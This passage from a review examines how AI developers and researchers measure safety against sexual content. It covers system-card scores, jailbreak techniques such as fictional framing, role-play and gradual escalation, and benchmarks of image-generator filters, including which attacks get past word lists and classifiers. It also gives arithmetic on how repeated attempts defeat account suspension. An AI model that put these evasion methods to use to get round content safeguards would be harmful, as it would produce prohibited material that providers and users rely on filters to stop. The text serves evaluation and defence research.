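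OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives a separate score for sexual content, which is the share of test conversations in which the model produced nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.974. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which Sol replaced, had scored 0.970, so the failure rate nearly tripled, from 3.0% to 8.6%. Sexual content was one of only two categories in which Sol was significantly worse than its predecessor. OpenAI applies an extra safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotica from reaching users. On sexual content involving minors, which is scored separately, Sol scored 0.922, not significantly different from its predecessor's 0.939.

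OpenAI built the test from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it ran the models without the finished product's safeguards, so these failure rates do not describe ordinary use. The scores are more useful for tracking one developer's models over time. They rose from 0.836 for the original GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.989 for its May version, then fell to 0.970 for its June version and 0.914 for Sol.

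OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it did at least as well as Sol on all the safety evaluations and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. The company now calls its measure the safe completion rate. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers biological, violent and cybersecurity risks but not sexual content, so Astra's high refusal rates on that set aren't evidence that it resists sexual jailbreaks.

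Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a single harmless response rate across 16 policy areas and seven languages. This is the share of harmful single requests for which the reply did not help with the harm. The rate was 94.67% when Anthropic tested the model through its programming interface without a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a developer puts ahead of the user's conversation. Adding the system prompt used on claude.ai, the company's consumer website, raised the rate to 99.53%.

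A pooled rate is a poor guide to any one area. If 16 areas have equally many prompts, and a model responds harmlessly to 99% of them in 15 areas but only 80% in the other, the pooled rate is still 97.8%. However, Anthropic attributes most of the latest model's decline to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence.

Google publishes only changes in its safety test results from one model to the next. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists sexually explicit content as one of six things its safety policies aim to prevent, but combines all six in its results. On the main text test, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model did 1.17 percentage points worse than the one before it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.4 points. Adding the two changes would not reliably show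 whether the series got worse overall, because Google revises its tests between cards and warns against comparing results across them. Without a starting level, readers also can't tell whether a one-point change is a large or small share of the failures.

Nobody can rank the three companies on sexual content from these figures. OpenAI's 91.4% comes from conversations picked because earlier models failed on them. Anthropic's 99.53% comes from a broad set of requests, only some of which can have been sexual, and was measured with a system prompt in place. The companies' rules also differ, so the same reply could lower one company's score but not another's. A fair comparison would need the same requests, the same definition of a violation and the same choice of active safeguards.

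### Stories, roles and unfamiliar languages

The ordinary safety scores in a system card mostly cover requests that don't try to jailbreak the model. People who do try have long shared the prompts that worked. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected jailbreak prompts that users had posted online and tested them on language models. Its title comes from a much-copied prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character with no restrictions. Such a collection is a valuable record of what people tried, but it probably overstates how well the average attempt works, because few people share a prompt that failed. It also goes out of date quickly, since developers can read the same forums and train their models against the prompts.

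Most jailbreaks for text models use one or more of a few techniques. One is fictional framing, in which the user presents the request as part of a story. This supports the competing-objectives explanation, because the model has learned to write good fiction as well as to refuse. Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5 was susceptible to fictional and role-play framings. Its reviewers also found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that could make a harmful request look legitimate, although their example came from tests on violent extremism.

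Fiction plays a different part in sexual requests than in most others. Someone who asks for an erotic story usually wants the story itself, whereas someone who puts a question about explosives into a story wants only the facts. The fictional frame therefore usually describes a sexual request accurately, and a model that treats it as a warning sign will turn away novelists. The frame becomes a disguise mainly when the character is a thinly veiled real person.

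Assigned roles work in a similar way. When the user gives the model a character to play, staying in character competes with refusing. Chua and colleagues' measurements of a model under a persona fit this explanation well. In companion chatbots this conflict is always present, because the developer designed the product to play an affectionate partner and a refusal interrupts that role.

Results with unusual languages and encodings support the other explanation, mismatched generalisation. The clearest case is Wei and colleagues' experiment with encoded text. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash provides weaker but more recent evidence, as it improved slightly on the main text test but got 5.4 points worse on the multilingual test. Google's reviewers judged the flagged losses to be overwhelmingly either grading errors or minor, so the score may greatly overstate the real gap between languages.

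### Escalation over many turns

Gradual escalation suits sexual content better than other forms of pressure do, because a romance already develops in small steps and no obvious point separates a permitted love scene from a prohibited one. Each new request differs only slightly from what the model has already written, so refusing it would be inconsistent with that text. This is a case of competing objectives. Mismatched generalisation may also contribute if most refusal-training examples are short and the conversation is long.

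To test for this, Anthropic has its policy experts write a description of a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model then plays that user. A conversation counts as appropriate only if the tested model behaves well throughout. Reviewers saw two recurring weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. It sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Google also named jailbreaks and decline over long conversations as main risks of Gemini 3 Pro.

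In Anthropic's child-safety tests, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single requests but behaved appropriately in only 84% of conversations. The greater number of replies in a conversation explains little of this difference, because at a failure rate of 0.1% per reply, 99% of ten-reply conversations would contain no failure. The conversations must have been harder in some other way, perhaps because they escalated, or because the simulated users were more skilful and the grading stricter than in the single-request test. With the claude.ai system prompt, the model behaved appropriately in every conversation, so the test found this weakness in the model on its own but not in the consumer product.

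Anthropic also ran conversations in which the simulated user wanted technical help to build or scale systems for making or distributing abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. A small number of replies gave some assistance, and additional safeguards reduced that number. Such tests are relevant to evaluating text models because these models can help people produce sexual images even if they can't generate images themselves.

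OpenAI uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and it scores the worst case. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. If each attempt independently had a probability *p* of working, the model's success rate would be

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success (*p* = 2%), the chance that every attempt fails is 98% with one attempt, 82% with ten and 36% with fifty. The same model can therefore look very safe or rather unsafe depending on how many attempts the developer assumes an attacker will make. Attackers can easily retry in a chat window, unless the provider acts on repeated violations.

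GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models in this test, against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training and that differed considerably from those it was trained on. This is evidence that training against some jailbreaks now protects against unfamiliar ones. Wei and colleagues did not find such protection in 2023. The result supports the view that models learn roughly the intended behaviour, with gaps, rather than only narrow substitutes for it. Sexual requests would be a harder test of this view, because the intended behaviour is less settled for them than for requests about weapons.

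### How grading changes the result

A person or, more often, another model judges whether each reply counts as a success for the attacker. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing methods significantly overstated the effectiveness of jailbreaks compared with human judgment. Part of the reason was that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so its replies may be vague, wrong or irrelevant. A grader that looks only for refusals counts such replies as successes. Their StrongREJECT benchmark instead measures how much useful information a reply gives towards the forbidden request.

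In the following invented example, two rules are used to grade the same 100 replies to requests for a prohibited explicit scene. The first counts any reply that does not open with a refusal, and the second counts only replies that contain the scene.

| What the model wrote | Replies | Successes if any non-refusal counts | Successes if only the prohibited scene counts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A refusal and nothing more | 40 | 0 | 0 |
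| Eager agreement, then a scene that stays within the rules | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Confused or irrelevant text | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| The explicit scene | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| An opening refusal, then the explicit scene | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Attack success rate** | **100** | **55%** | **20%** |

The lenient rule nearly triples the attack success rate here. It also misses the five replies that refuse and then comply, so searching for refusal phrases can both overcount and undercount successful attacks.

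StrongREJECT's standard needs some adapting for erotica. A grader can reasonably count a garbled poison recipe as a failed attack because it is useless to the person who asked for it, but a clumsy sex scene is still explicit and still breaks the rule. Loss of capability therefore probably inflates success rates less for sexual content than for technical instructions. The more likely error is to mistake an enthusiastic response for an explicit one, as in the second row of the table.

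Strict graders make mistakes as well. If *r* is the true share of prohibited replies, *s* the share of those that the grader catches and *f* the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

*s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*).

With *r* = 1%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 3%, the measured rate is 3.9%, and about three quarters of the flagged replies are acceptable. As a model becomes safer, the grader's mistakes account for more of its score. Anthropic says that it deliberately grades harmful requests conservatively to see more kinds of possible failure, and that it flagged many replies that actively discouraged drug use. Small differences between recent models' scores may result as much from grading choices as from the models themselves.

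### How often people try, and whether anyone is harmed

A success rate doesn't measure how often people attempt a jailbreak. A million people using a jailbreak that works 1% of the time will produce more sexual content than ten people using one that works half the time. OpenAI states that its error rates do not represent average traffic, and Lai's twenty prompts were never meant to. Lai mentions that nearly half the messages to SnehAI, a sexual-health chatbot for young people in India, concerned personal questions about sexual and reproductive health, but that figure cannot show how often people ask a general chatbot for erotica.

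Counts of sexual coercion or attempted jailbreaks in real conversations depend heavily on the search terms used. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) uses ten keyword patterns for a category it calls sexual coercion. Several of them match a plain request for an erotic story, which some services allow. The patterns would also miss a romance that became explicit without using any of the listed words. A count based on them would measure sexual vocabulary better than it would measure coercion or attempted jailbreaks.

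The experiments also don't show whether a permitted erotic story harms anyone, because they end when the model replies. They measure whether the reply follows a rule, so a company can turn a failure into a success by changing the rule, as OpenAI nearly did with its adult mode. Lai cites concerns about emotional dependence and privacy, but also the worry that heavy restriction treats normal sexuality as a disorder and excludes people who benefit from AI companions. To find out who is right, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who had no access.

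## Experiments on image generators and their filters

Image systems are easier to test in parts than text models because their filters are separate programs. Researchers can keep the generator and the prompts fixed, swap one filter for another and see what changes. They mostly have to test a text model as a whole, because its refusals come from the same parameters as its answers. Most experiments on image systems use open-weight generators, so the results may not apply to commercial products.

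### Prompt filters

Zhang and colleagues fitted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four filters, first one at a time and then together. Two filters checked the prompt (a list of forbidden words and a classifier), and two were output classifiers, one specialised in nudity and one meant for offensive images in general. They sampled 50 prompts for explicit pornography and altered them with five published jailbreak methods. They again measured the risk ratio, which gives each prompt two chances to produce a risky image. The table gives the results for the unaltered prompts and for two of the five methods.

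| Filter on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unaltered prompts | Flagged words replaced | Whole prompt rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word list | 0% | 90% | 54% |
| Prompt classifier | 4% | 10% | 56% |
| Nudity classifier for images | 14% | 24% | 58% |
| General classifier for images | 72% | 86% | 82% |
| All four together | 0% | 4% | 48% |

The word list stopped every unaltered prompt but almost none of those in which the attack had replaced the flagged words. This is a clear example of the filter-generator discrepancy, because the list only matches strings of letters, while the generator responds to a numerical representation of the prompt, which the attack keeps close to that of the original. The prompt classifier, which also uses a numerical representation, stopped nine in ten of the altered prompts. It did much worse when a language model had rewritten the whole prompt so that the sexual meaning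 was only implied.

The 90% at the top of the word list's range was its worst result against five attacks. The other four scored between 2% and 54%. The 0% at the bottom overstates the list's effectiveness, because Zhang and colleagues built the list from the most frequent risky words in their own benchmark. Even so, about 2% of the benchmark's full set of explicit prompts got past it.

The result also depends on the generator. Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, produces a risky image for 98% of plainly worded explicit prompts when nothing filters them, so the filter is almost the only obstacle for an attacker. The 90% therefore measures how weak the word list is, and a current product's generator may itself be harder to get explicit images from. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable generators are riskier overall, since the average risk ratio across their 14 categories rises from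 79% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 92% for Stable Diffusion 3. For explicit pornography, however, the oldest model has the highest ratio, and Stable Diffusion 3 scores 83%.

A word list does far worse on prompts its makers have not seen. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 prompt filters on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 prohibited prompts and 2,000 jailbreak prompts. The word list in this test was a different one, and it caught 30.5% of the 521 sexual prompts.

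People checked the labels in this benchmark. When Jin and colleagues had annotators relabel I2P, a widely used older collection of 4,703 prompts, the share labeled as sexual content fell from 17.7% to 2.6%. The annotators judged 36.3% of the collection to be safe or irrelevant. Using the original labels to measure how well a filter catches sexual prompts would therefore count many correct decisions as misses.

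The following figures are for nine of the 12 filters. NSFW stands for "not safe for work", the usual label for sexual or otherwise offensive material.

| Prompt filter | Sexual prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% | 13.8% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 86.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown examples | 84.3% | 6.7% |
| DistilBERT Text Checker | 75.6% | 2.2% |
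| Google's moderation service | 71.4% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 69.7% | 0.1% |
| Microsoft Azure's moderation service | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Word list | 30.5% | 1.6% |

Jin and colleagues rank GPT-4o-mini with examples first in overall accuracy, at 87%. The larger GPT-4o comes last of the 12, behind even the word list, because it blocked more than half of the harmless prompts.

This ranking depends on the mix of prompts, though. More than a third of the test prompts were prohibited, and a real service probably receives a much smaller share. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were sexual and the rest harmless, GPT-4o-mini with examples would catch 84 of the 100 and block about 660 harmless ones. OpenAI's service would catch 70 and block about 14 harmless ones. A company could reasonably prefer OpenAI's service, especially with an output classifier behind it. OpenAI's service also did best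 on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the probability that a filter scores a random prohibited prompt higher than a random harmless one. It scored 0.93 and GPT-4o-mini 0.85, although this measure favours filters that return graded scores over those that answer yes or no.

The 2,000 jailbreak prompts came from the same word-replacing method that got past Zhang and colleagues' word list. In this benchmark, the word list caught 13% of the prompts in their original form, while the NSFW-Text-Classifier and GPT-4o-mini each caught about 98%. Results from two independent benchmarks thus show that filters that consider the whole prompt easily catch this attack, though it often gets past word lists.

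### Output classifiers

The general image classifier in the first table, which mostly detects other kinds of content, let through 72% of the unaltered explicit prompts. When Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on images directly, this classifier recognised 79% of pictures of weapons and conflict but only about 10% of explicit ones. The nudity classifier recognised 98% of the explicit pictures but only 3% of those of weapons and conflict.

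Results pooled across categories are hard to apply to sexual content. Jin and colleagues tested seven image filters on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 prohibited images from ten generators, all checked by people. GPT-4o caught 86% of the prohibited images and wrongly blocked 3% of the harmless ones. A dedicated NSFW classifier came second, catching 55%, while Azure's service caught 21% and OpenAI's caught 4%. But the prohibited images ranged from nudity to disinformation, so a service built to detect only a few kinds of content would score badly even if it detected those well. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a collection of 10,000 real and AI-generated images, allows for this by matching what each classifier covers to the benchmark's 11 unsafe categories.

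Speed also limits the choice of filter. In a test by Jin and colleagues, Llava Guard, an open model that interprets images and text together, took more than 12 seconds per image, while the dedicated classifiers took about a fifth of a second. Few people would wait 12 seconds for every picture, and two of the three dedicated classifiers also caught more of the prohibited images.

The largest test aimed at nudity is an audit by Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*. They generated 36,000 prohibited images, varying the harmless elements around the prohibited content. The classifiers they tested included general models such as GPT-4o and Google's Gemini. Depending on the classifier, they missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images.

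Xie and colleagues call these changes in the surroundings "context shifts." Most classifiers easily block a nude figure alone in an empty scene, but they can miss the same nudity in a scene full of ordinary things. One likely reason is that the ordinary parts dilute the score. Suppose a classifier scores each part of a picture and averages the results, giving 0.95 to parts that show nudity and 0.02 to everything else. A picture that is 60% nude figure scores 0.58, while one that is 8% nude figure scores 0.09 and passes almost any threshold. Real classifiers weigh the parts less crudely, but many compress the whole picture into a single list of numbers before classifying it, which can lose a small detail.

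Training examples may add to the problem. If most of the nude pictures in a classifier's training data share certain settings and compositions, the classifier will partly learn to detect those instead of nudity, and it will then treat an unfamiliar setting as evidence that a picture is harmless. Developers can't fix this by making classifiers ignore context, because a setting such as a museum gallery or an operating theatre often changes whether a nude body breaks the rules.

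All of the audit's images were prohibited, so a classifier that blocked every picture would have missed none. The classifier with the lowest miss rate, 4.1%, may therefore be more accurate or merely stricter. Xie and colleagues also designed their images to expose failures, so the percentages don't estimate how often prohibited images get through in ordinary use.

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) showed that a stricter filter can stop attacks that get past a permissive one. They work at White Circle, a company that sells AI security services. They used OpenAI's moderation to filter both the prompts and the images of FLUX.2, a recent open-weight generator, and retrained two earlier attack methods against this setup. With a permissive threshold of 0.85 for sexual content, the two methods produced explicit images in 8% and 13% of attempts. Lowering the threshold to 0.05,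 without changing the generator, reduced both rates to zero. Training the methods directly against the strict setting did not help, because they had almost no successes to learn from. An output filter this strict will also block permitted images, but the experiment did not measure how many.

### Filters in combination

Filters with different blind spots should catch some of the prompts that the others miss. In Zhang and colleagues' test, adding three other filters to a word list cut the success rate of the attack that replaced flagged words from 90% to 4%. It cut the success rate of the attack that rewrote the whole prompt only from 54% to 48%.

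A rough calculation suggests that prompts that got past one of the four filters tended to get past the others. If the filters had failed independently, the rewriting attack's success rate against all four together would be roughly the product of its separate rates (54%, 56%, 58% and 82%), which is 14%. That is somewhat too low, because some rewritten prompts would have failed to produce a risky image even without a filter, and the multiplication counts those failures four times. Since 82% succeeded against the general classifier, at least that share must produce risky images unfiltered, and correcting for this raises the estimate to at most 26%. The actual rate against all four was nearly twice that.

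Oddly, rewriting also helped against the nudity classifier, which doesn't take the prompt as input. The rewritten prompts may have produced explicit pictures in settings unfamiliar to the classifier, which would fit Xie and colleagues' findings. They may also have produced milder pictures that the classifier correctly passed and the researchers' detector wrongly counted as explicit. The published rates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

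Jin and colleagues measured far lower success rates with a better prompt filter. They placed GPT-4o-mini before the generator and a dedicated NSFW classifier after it, then ran five attacks on 400 prompts covering several kinds of prohibited content. Across the seven generators for which they give figures, no attack succeeded more than 8.25% of the time. The word-replacing attack succeeded about 5% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Zhang and colleagues had measured 64% for the same attack, averaged over all their categories, on the closely related version 1.4 with only a word list. The two benchmarks use different prompts and count successes slightly differently, but most of that drop must come from the filters. Jin and colleagues did not test the rewriting attack that worked so well against Zhang and colleagues' combined filters, so the low rates may partly reflect their choice of attacks.

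Many prompts that got past the filters still failed to produce prohibited images. Two of the attacks evaded both filters with about half or more of their prompts, but only between 2% and 8% of their prompts produced prohibited images. The rewording that got a prompt past the filters had usually made it harmless, so the generator drew an innocent picture. Counting only the prompts that passed the filters would therefore have overstated the danger of these attacks many times over. People checked the successes that GPT-4o had counted and confirmed nearly all of them, which lowered the success rates by half a percentage point or less.

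### Unsafe images from ordinary prompts

An image generator can also produce sexual pictures that nobody asked for. A prompt leaves most of a picture unspecified, and the generator fills in the rest with what usually appeared in training images paired with similar words. If those images were often sexualised, the result may be too. Prompt filters are of little use here because the prompt contains nothing objectionable, so detection depends on the output classifier.

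ART, a 2024 system for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), was an early attempt to study systematically how prompts that look safe can lead image generators to produce unsafe images. Its developers trained models to search for such prompts and found them for popular open-weight generators. They wanted to protect ordinary users, who might come across an unsafe image by accident.

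The prompts in the I2P collection come from a website where people share AI-generated images, and Jin and colleagues' annotators found more than a third of them safe or irrelevant. When Zhang and colleagues ran 3,270 I2P prompts through eight generators, automatic classifiers flagged 32% of the images as pornographic, violent, disturbing or illegal. They attribute risky images from older collections like this one mainly to vague prompts and the randomness of the generators. The 32% suggests that safe prompts can produce unsafe images, but it doesn't measure how often, because the classifiers raise false alarms and it isn't known how many of the flagged images came from prompts that people considered safe.

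ART's results also seem specific to the systems of their time. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tried its original models on their strictly filtered version of FLUX.2, human reviewers confirmed no prohibited images. The problem persists in commercial products, however. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), security testers found that Grok would create images of nude women with little or no instruction.

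### Tests of commercial products

Those testers were from Mindgard, the British company whose tests of ChatGPT the BBC reported in June 2026. In both cases, a simple prompt that did not ask for sexual or violent images was enough to produce them. The News International reported that the ChatGPT tests used GPT-5.4, by then no longer the newest version, and that the researchers also warned that the model could be misused to make sexual deepfakes of real people. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reports that the testers told journalists they had since found ways around the safeguards OpenAI added in response. None of these reports gives a success rate, so they show that the failure was possible but not how often the prompts worked.

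In White Circle's study, which became news in October 2026, an automated search for jailbreaks obtained prohibited images from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 with up to 13% of its prompts. The researchers generated three images per prompt and counted a success if at least one broke the rules. If the three outcomes were independent, 13% per prompt would mean about 4.5% per image. The researchers first used 2,500 image requests per run to find approaches that worked, then measured the success rate of the best ones, so someone starting from nothing should expect a lower rate.

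Mindgard and White Circle both sell security services and gain customers when existing safeguards look weak. However, Kharlapenko and colleagues spend much of the White Circle study showing that earlier researchers had exaggerated this weakness. They compared popular automatic detectors with human labels for about 1,300 images. On images from DALL-E 3, the nudity detector NudeNet flagged only 8% of those that people had labeled explicit. InternVL2, a general model that earlier studies had used as a judge, flagged 79%, but about two thirds of all the images it flagged were not explicit.

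An attack that learns from such a detector learns to produce whatever the detector scores as a success. One method that succeeded 100% of the time by its own measure scored 0% with a judge that Kharlapenko and colleagues had checked against human labels. Two of the five attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark also failed against DALL-E 3. Kharlapenko and colleagues reproduced the two attacks' published results on the original open systems to within a few points, but against DALL-E 3 neither produced a single image that people confirmed as prohibited.

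The human labels are also open to doubt. The annotators belonged to the research team, and their agreement on nudity was moderate, between 0.46 and 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since teammates using the same written definition disagreed this often about what is explicit, a difference of a few percentage points between two studies means little.

Xie and colleagues used the failures from their audit to train a language model that rewrites prompts, and report that it raised the chance of getting a prohibited image from DALL-E 3 from zero to over 50%. That is about four times White Circle's highest rate for the same product. The two groups used different requests and judged the images differently, and OpenAI can change a product's filters at any time without announcing it. White Circle's figure is more cautious because it required people to confirm each success. Both results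 indicate that DALL-E 3 was less secure than its responses to plain requests would suggest.

Kern (2026) reports in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, that newer models are even more vulnerable to the White Circle attack than older ones. This may be because more capable generators are better at following indirect descriptions, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, which would make an attack that only hints at the desired image more effective. Wei and colleagues found something similar in text models, where GPT-4 complied with encoded requests that its predecessor could not read.

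In another White Circle experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 prompts that other researchers had prepared against an old version of Stable Diffusion. An automatic judge counted about 0.8% as successful on DALL-E 3 and none on the newer GPT-Image-2. The newer model may therefore be harder to attack with borrowed prompts, but easier to attack with a search aimed at it directly. Safety settings also complicate the comparison. OpenAI's API offers two levels of moderation for GPT-Image models, and the lower level is much more permissive, so a success rate for one of these models means little unless the study states which level it used.

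White Circle says that it coordinates with the affected companies before publication. It has withheld the attack prompts and the approaches that produced them.

### How repeated attempts change the odds

As with text models, a safeguard that fails rarely can still fail someone who keeps trying. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

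The table applies this to 13%, White Circle's highest rate, and to a rate of 3%, chosen for comparison.

| Attempts | 3% per attempt | 13% per attempt |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3% | 13% |
| 5 | 14% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 75% |
| 50 | 78% | 99.9% |

A product that blocks 97% of attempts therefore fails to stop about four in five people who try 50 times. If 13% of attempts succeed, three quarters of people succeed within ten attempts, or 30 images as White Circle counts them.

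Real attempts are not independent. A prompt filter that blocks a prompt once will normally block the identical prompt every time. The generator starts from fresh random noise for each image, so repeating a prompt that has passed the filter can help, but mostly if the prompt was already promising. Suppose that one approach in ten works 30% of the time and the other nine never work. The average success rate is 3%, as in the table. Someone who picks one approach at random and repeats it 50 times has only about a 10% chance of success, because nine of the ten approaches never work. Picking a new approach at random for each attempt raises the chance to 78%, the same as for independent attempts.

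An attacker who notices which prompts get further, however, can drop the hopeless approaches and refine the rest, so that later attempts succeed more often than earlier ones. White Circle's search did this automatically. The formula may therefore overestimate how well the safeguard withstands a patient attacker who learns in this way, though it underestimates the protection against someone who keeps resending the same prompt.

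A provider can cut the number of attempts short by suspending accounts. If it does so at the fifth blocked attempt, and every failure counts as a block, an attacker with a 3% success rate has a 14% chance of succeeding before the suspension, instead of 78% over 50 attempts. But not every failure triggers a block. In Jin and colleagues' experiments many altered prompts passed both filters and simply produced harmless pictures, which give the provider no obvious reason to act. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and gets blocked with probability *b*, the chance of succeeding before the *k*-th block is

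1 − (*b* / (*p* + *b*))ᵏ.

With *p* at 3%, *b* at 47% and *k* at 5, half of all attempts end in a harmless picture. Because these don't count as blocks, the attacker's chance of success is 27%, up from 14% if every failure counted. Even if every failure does count, five accounts with five attempts each raise the chance to 53%, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how much money and effort a new account takes. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home faces no such limit.

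Suspending accounts also requires a filter that rarely blocks harmless prompts. In Jin and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini with examples blocked 6.7% of them. At that rate, an ordinary user would reach five blocks in about 75 prompts, and a provider that suspended accounts at five blocks would soon lose most of its regular customers. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 0.14%, so the same user would reach five blocks in about 3,600 prompts.

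## Experiments on defences, and what they cost legitimate users

Most defences do well against the attacks their developers had in mind, but several that looked strong at first have failed against adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence. Defences can also block requests that the rules allow or make a system worse at ordinary tasks, so a low attack success rate means little without measurements of both effects.

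### Removing sexual images from the training data

The most direct way to stop an image generator from drawing naked bodies is to keep pictures of them out of its training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion tried this in 2022 with version 2.0, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared it with version 1.4 on the 4,703 prompts of the I2P collection. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of version 1.4's images and 417 of version 2.0's.

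Jin and colleagues' annotators judged that only 2.6% of I2P prompts ask for anything sexual. The comparison therefore mostly measures how often a model draws nudity that the prompt didn't request, and provides little evidence of how the model responds to a user who is trying to get it.

At that price, developers can't easily train the same model with and without filtering, so it is hard to tell what else the filtering changed. Users reported that version 2.0 produced worse images in general, and suspected that the missing data was the cause.

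It can also be hard to tell whether filtering explains why a model produces few explicit images. PixArt-alpha produced them for only 21% of explicit prompts, and its pictures often failed to match such prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect from this mismatch that the developers built suppression into the model's parameters, but a model trained on few explicit pictures might fail in the same way.

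### Steering the picture during generation

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes a little at each of about 50 steps until a picture is left. At every step it predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and then exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε(x_t, t) + α [ε(x_t, c, t) − ε(x_t, t)].

Here x_t is the noisy picture at step t, c is the prompt, ε(x_t, c, t) and ε(x_t, t) are the noise predictions with and without the prompt, and α > 1 sets how strongly the prompt counts. The model removes the combined prediction ε̃.

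Safe Latent Diffusion, a method from 2022, adds a similar term with the opposite sign for an unsafe concept, which steers the picture away from that concept as it forms. It needs no retraining, and a provider can adjust its strength, but stronger settings make ordinary pictures less realistic. Researchers often measure realism with the FID score, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better. Gandikota and colleagues cite scores of 14.5 without steering, 16.9 at a medium setting and 18.8 at the maximum.

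Zhang and colleagues found that steering methods did worse than retraining when one defence had to cover several kinds of prohibited content. Steering is also a step in the program that runs the model, so anyone who runs that program can leave it out.

### Concept erasure

Gandikota and colleagues moved the steering into the model's weights. Their training objective is

ε_new(x_t, c, t) ← ε_old(x_t, t) − η [ε_old(x_t, c, t) − ε_old(x_t, t)].

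x_t and t mean the same as before, and c is now the concept to erase, given as the single word "nudity". The original model predicts the noise ε_old, the edited model predicts the noise ε_new, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The arrow means that training adjusts the edited model until its prediction matches the right-hand side. The bracket contains what the word "nudity" adds to the original model's prediction. Because of the minus sign, the edited model learns to move the picture in the opposite direction when it receives that word. The method needs no collection of nude images, since the model being edited generates the training pictures and the original model supplies the target.

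The effect of the training depends on which parameters it changes. The cross-attention layers connect the prompt to the picture, so editing only these makes the model drop a concept when the prompt names it. This works well for removing a particular artist's style. To remove nudity, Gandikota and colleagues edited the other layers, because nudity often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it. The edited model produced 134 I2P images with exposed body parts, compared with 417 from the model trained on filtered data.

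They also measured how often an image classifier still recognised pictures of ten ordinary kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, as erasure got stronger.

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from the weakest to the strongest setting removed nine more points of nudity and cost 27 more points of accuracy.

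Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not get around the erasure even with access to the weights. Other researchers soon got around it by searching for unusual inputs that brought the concept back. Developers of erasure methods responded with adversarial training, which alternates between finding such inputs and erasing the concept again. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several generations of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the share of attempts that produced recognisable explicit nudity.

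| Model | Plain prompts | Best of five prompt attacks | Learned input | Text-free probe | FID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No erasure | 35.6% | 70.5% | 3.5% | 42.4% | 14.0 |
| ESD (Gandikota and colleagues, 2023) | 2.5% | 20.0% | 46.5% | 39.0% | 13.6 |
| AdvUnlearn (2024) | 0% | 0.7% | 49.3% | 44.9% | 15.4 |
| STEREO (2025) | 0% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 47.5% | 15.7 |
| VisualErase (2026) | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 15.5 |

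The learned input is a numerical stand-in for a word, and an attacker can supply it only if they control how the model runs. It did badly on the unedited model, so that column doesn't measure how much nudity a model can draw. The adversarially trained models did very well against the prompt attacks, which are closer to what an ordinary user could attempt. Another method, SalUn, resisted every text-based attack in the test, but its FID score more than doubled to 31.1.

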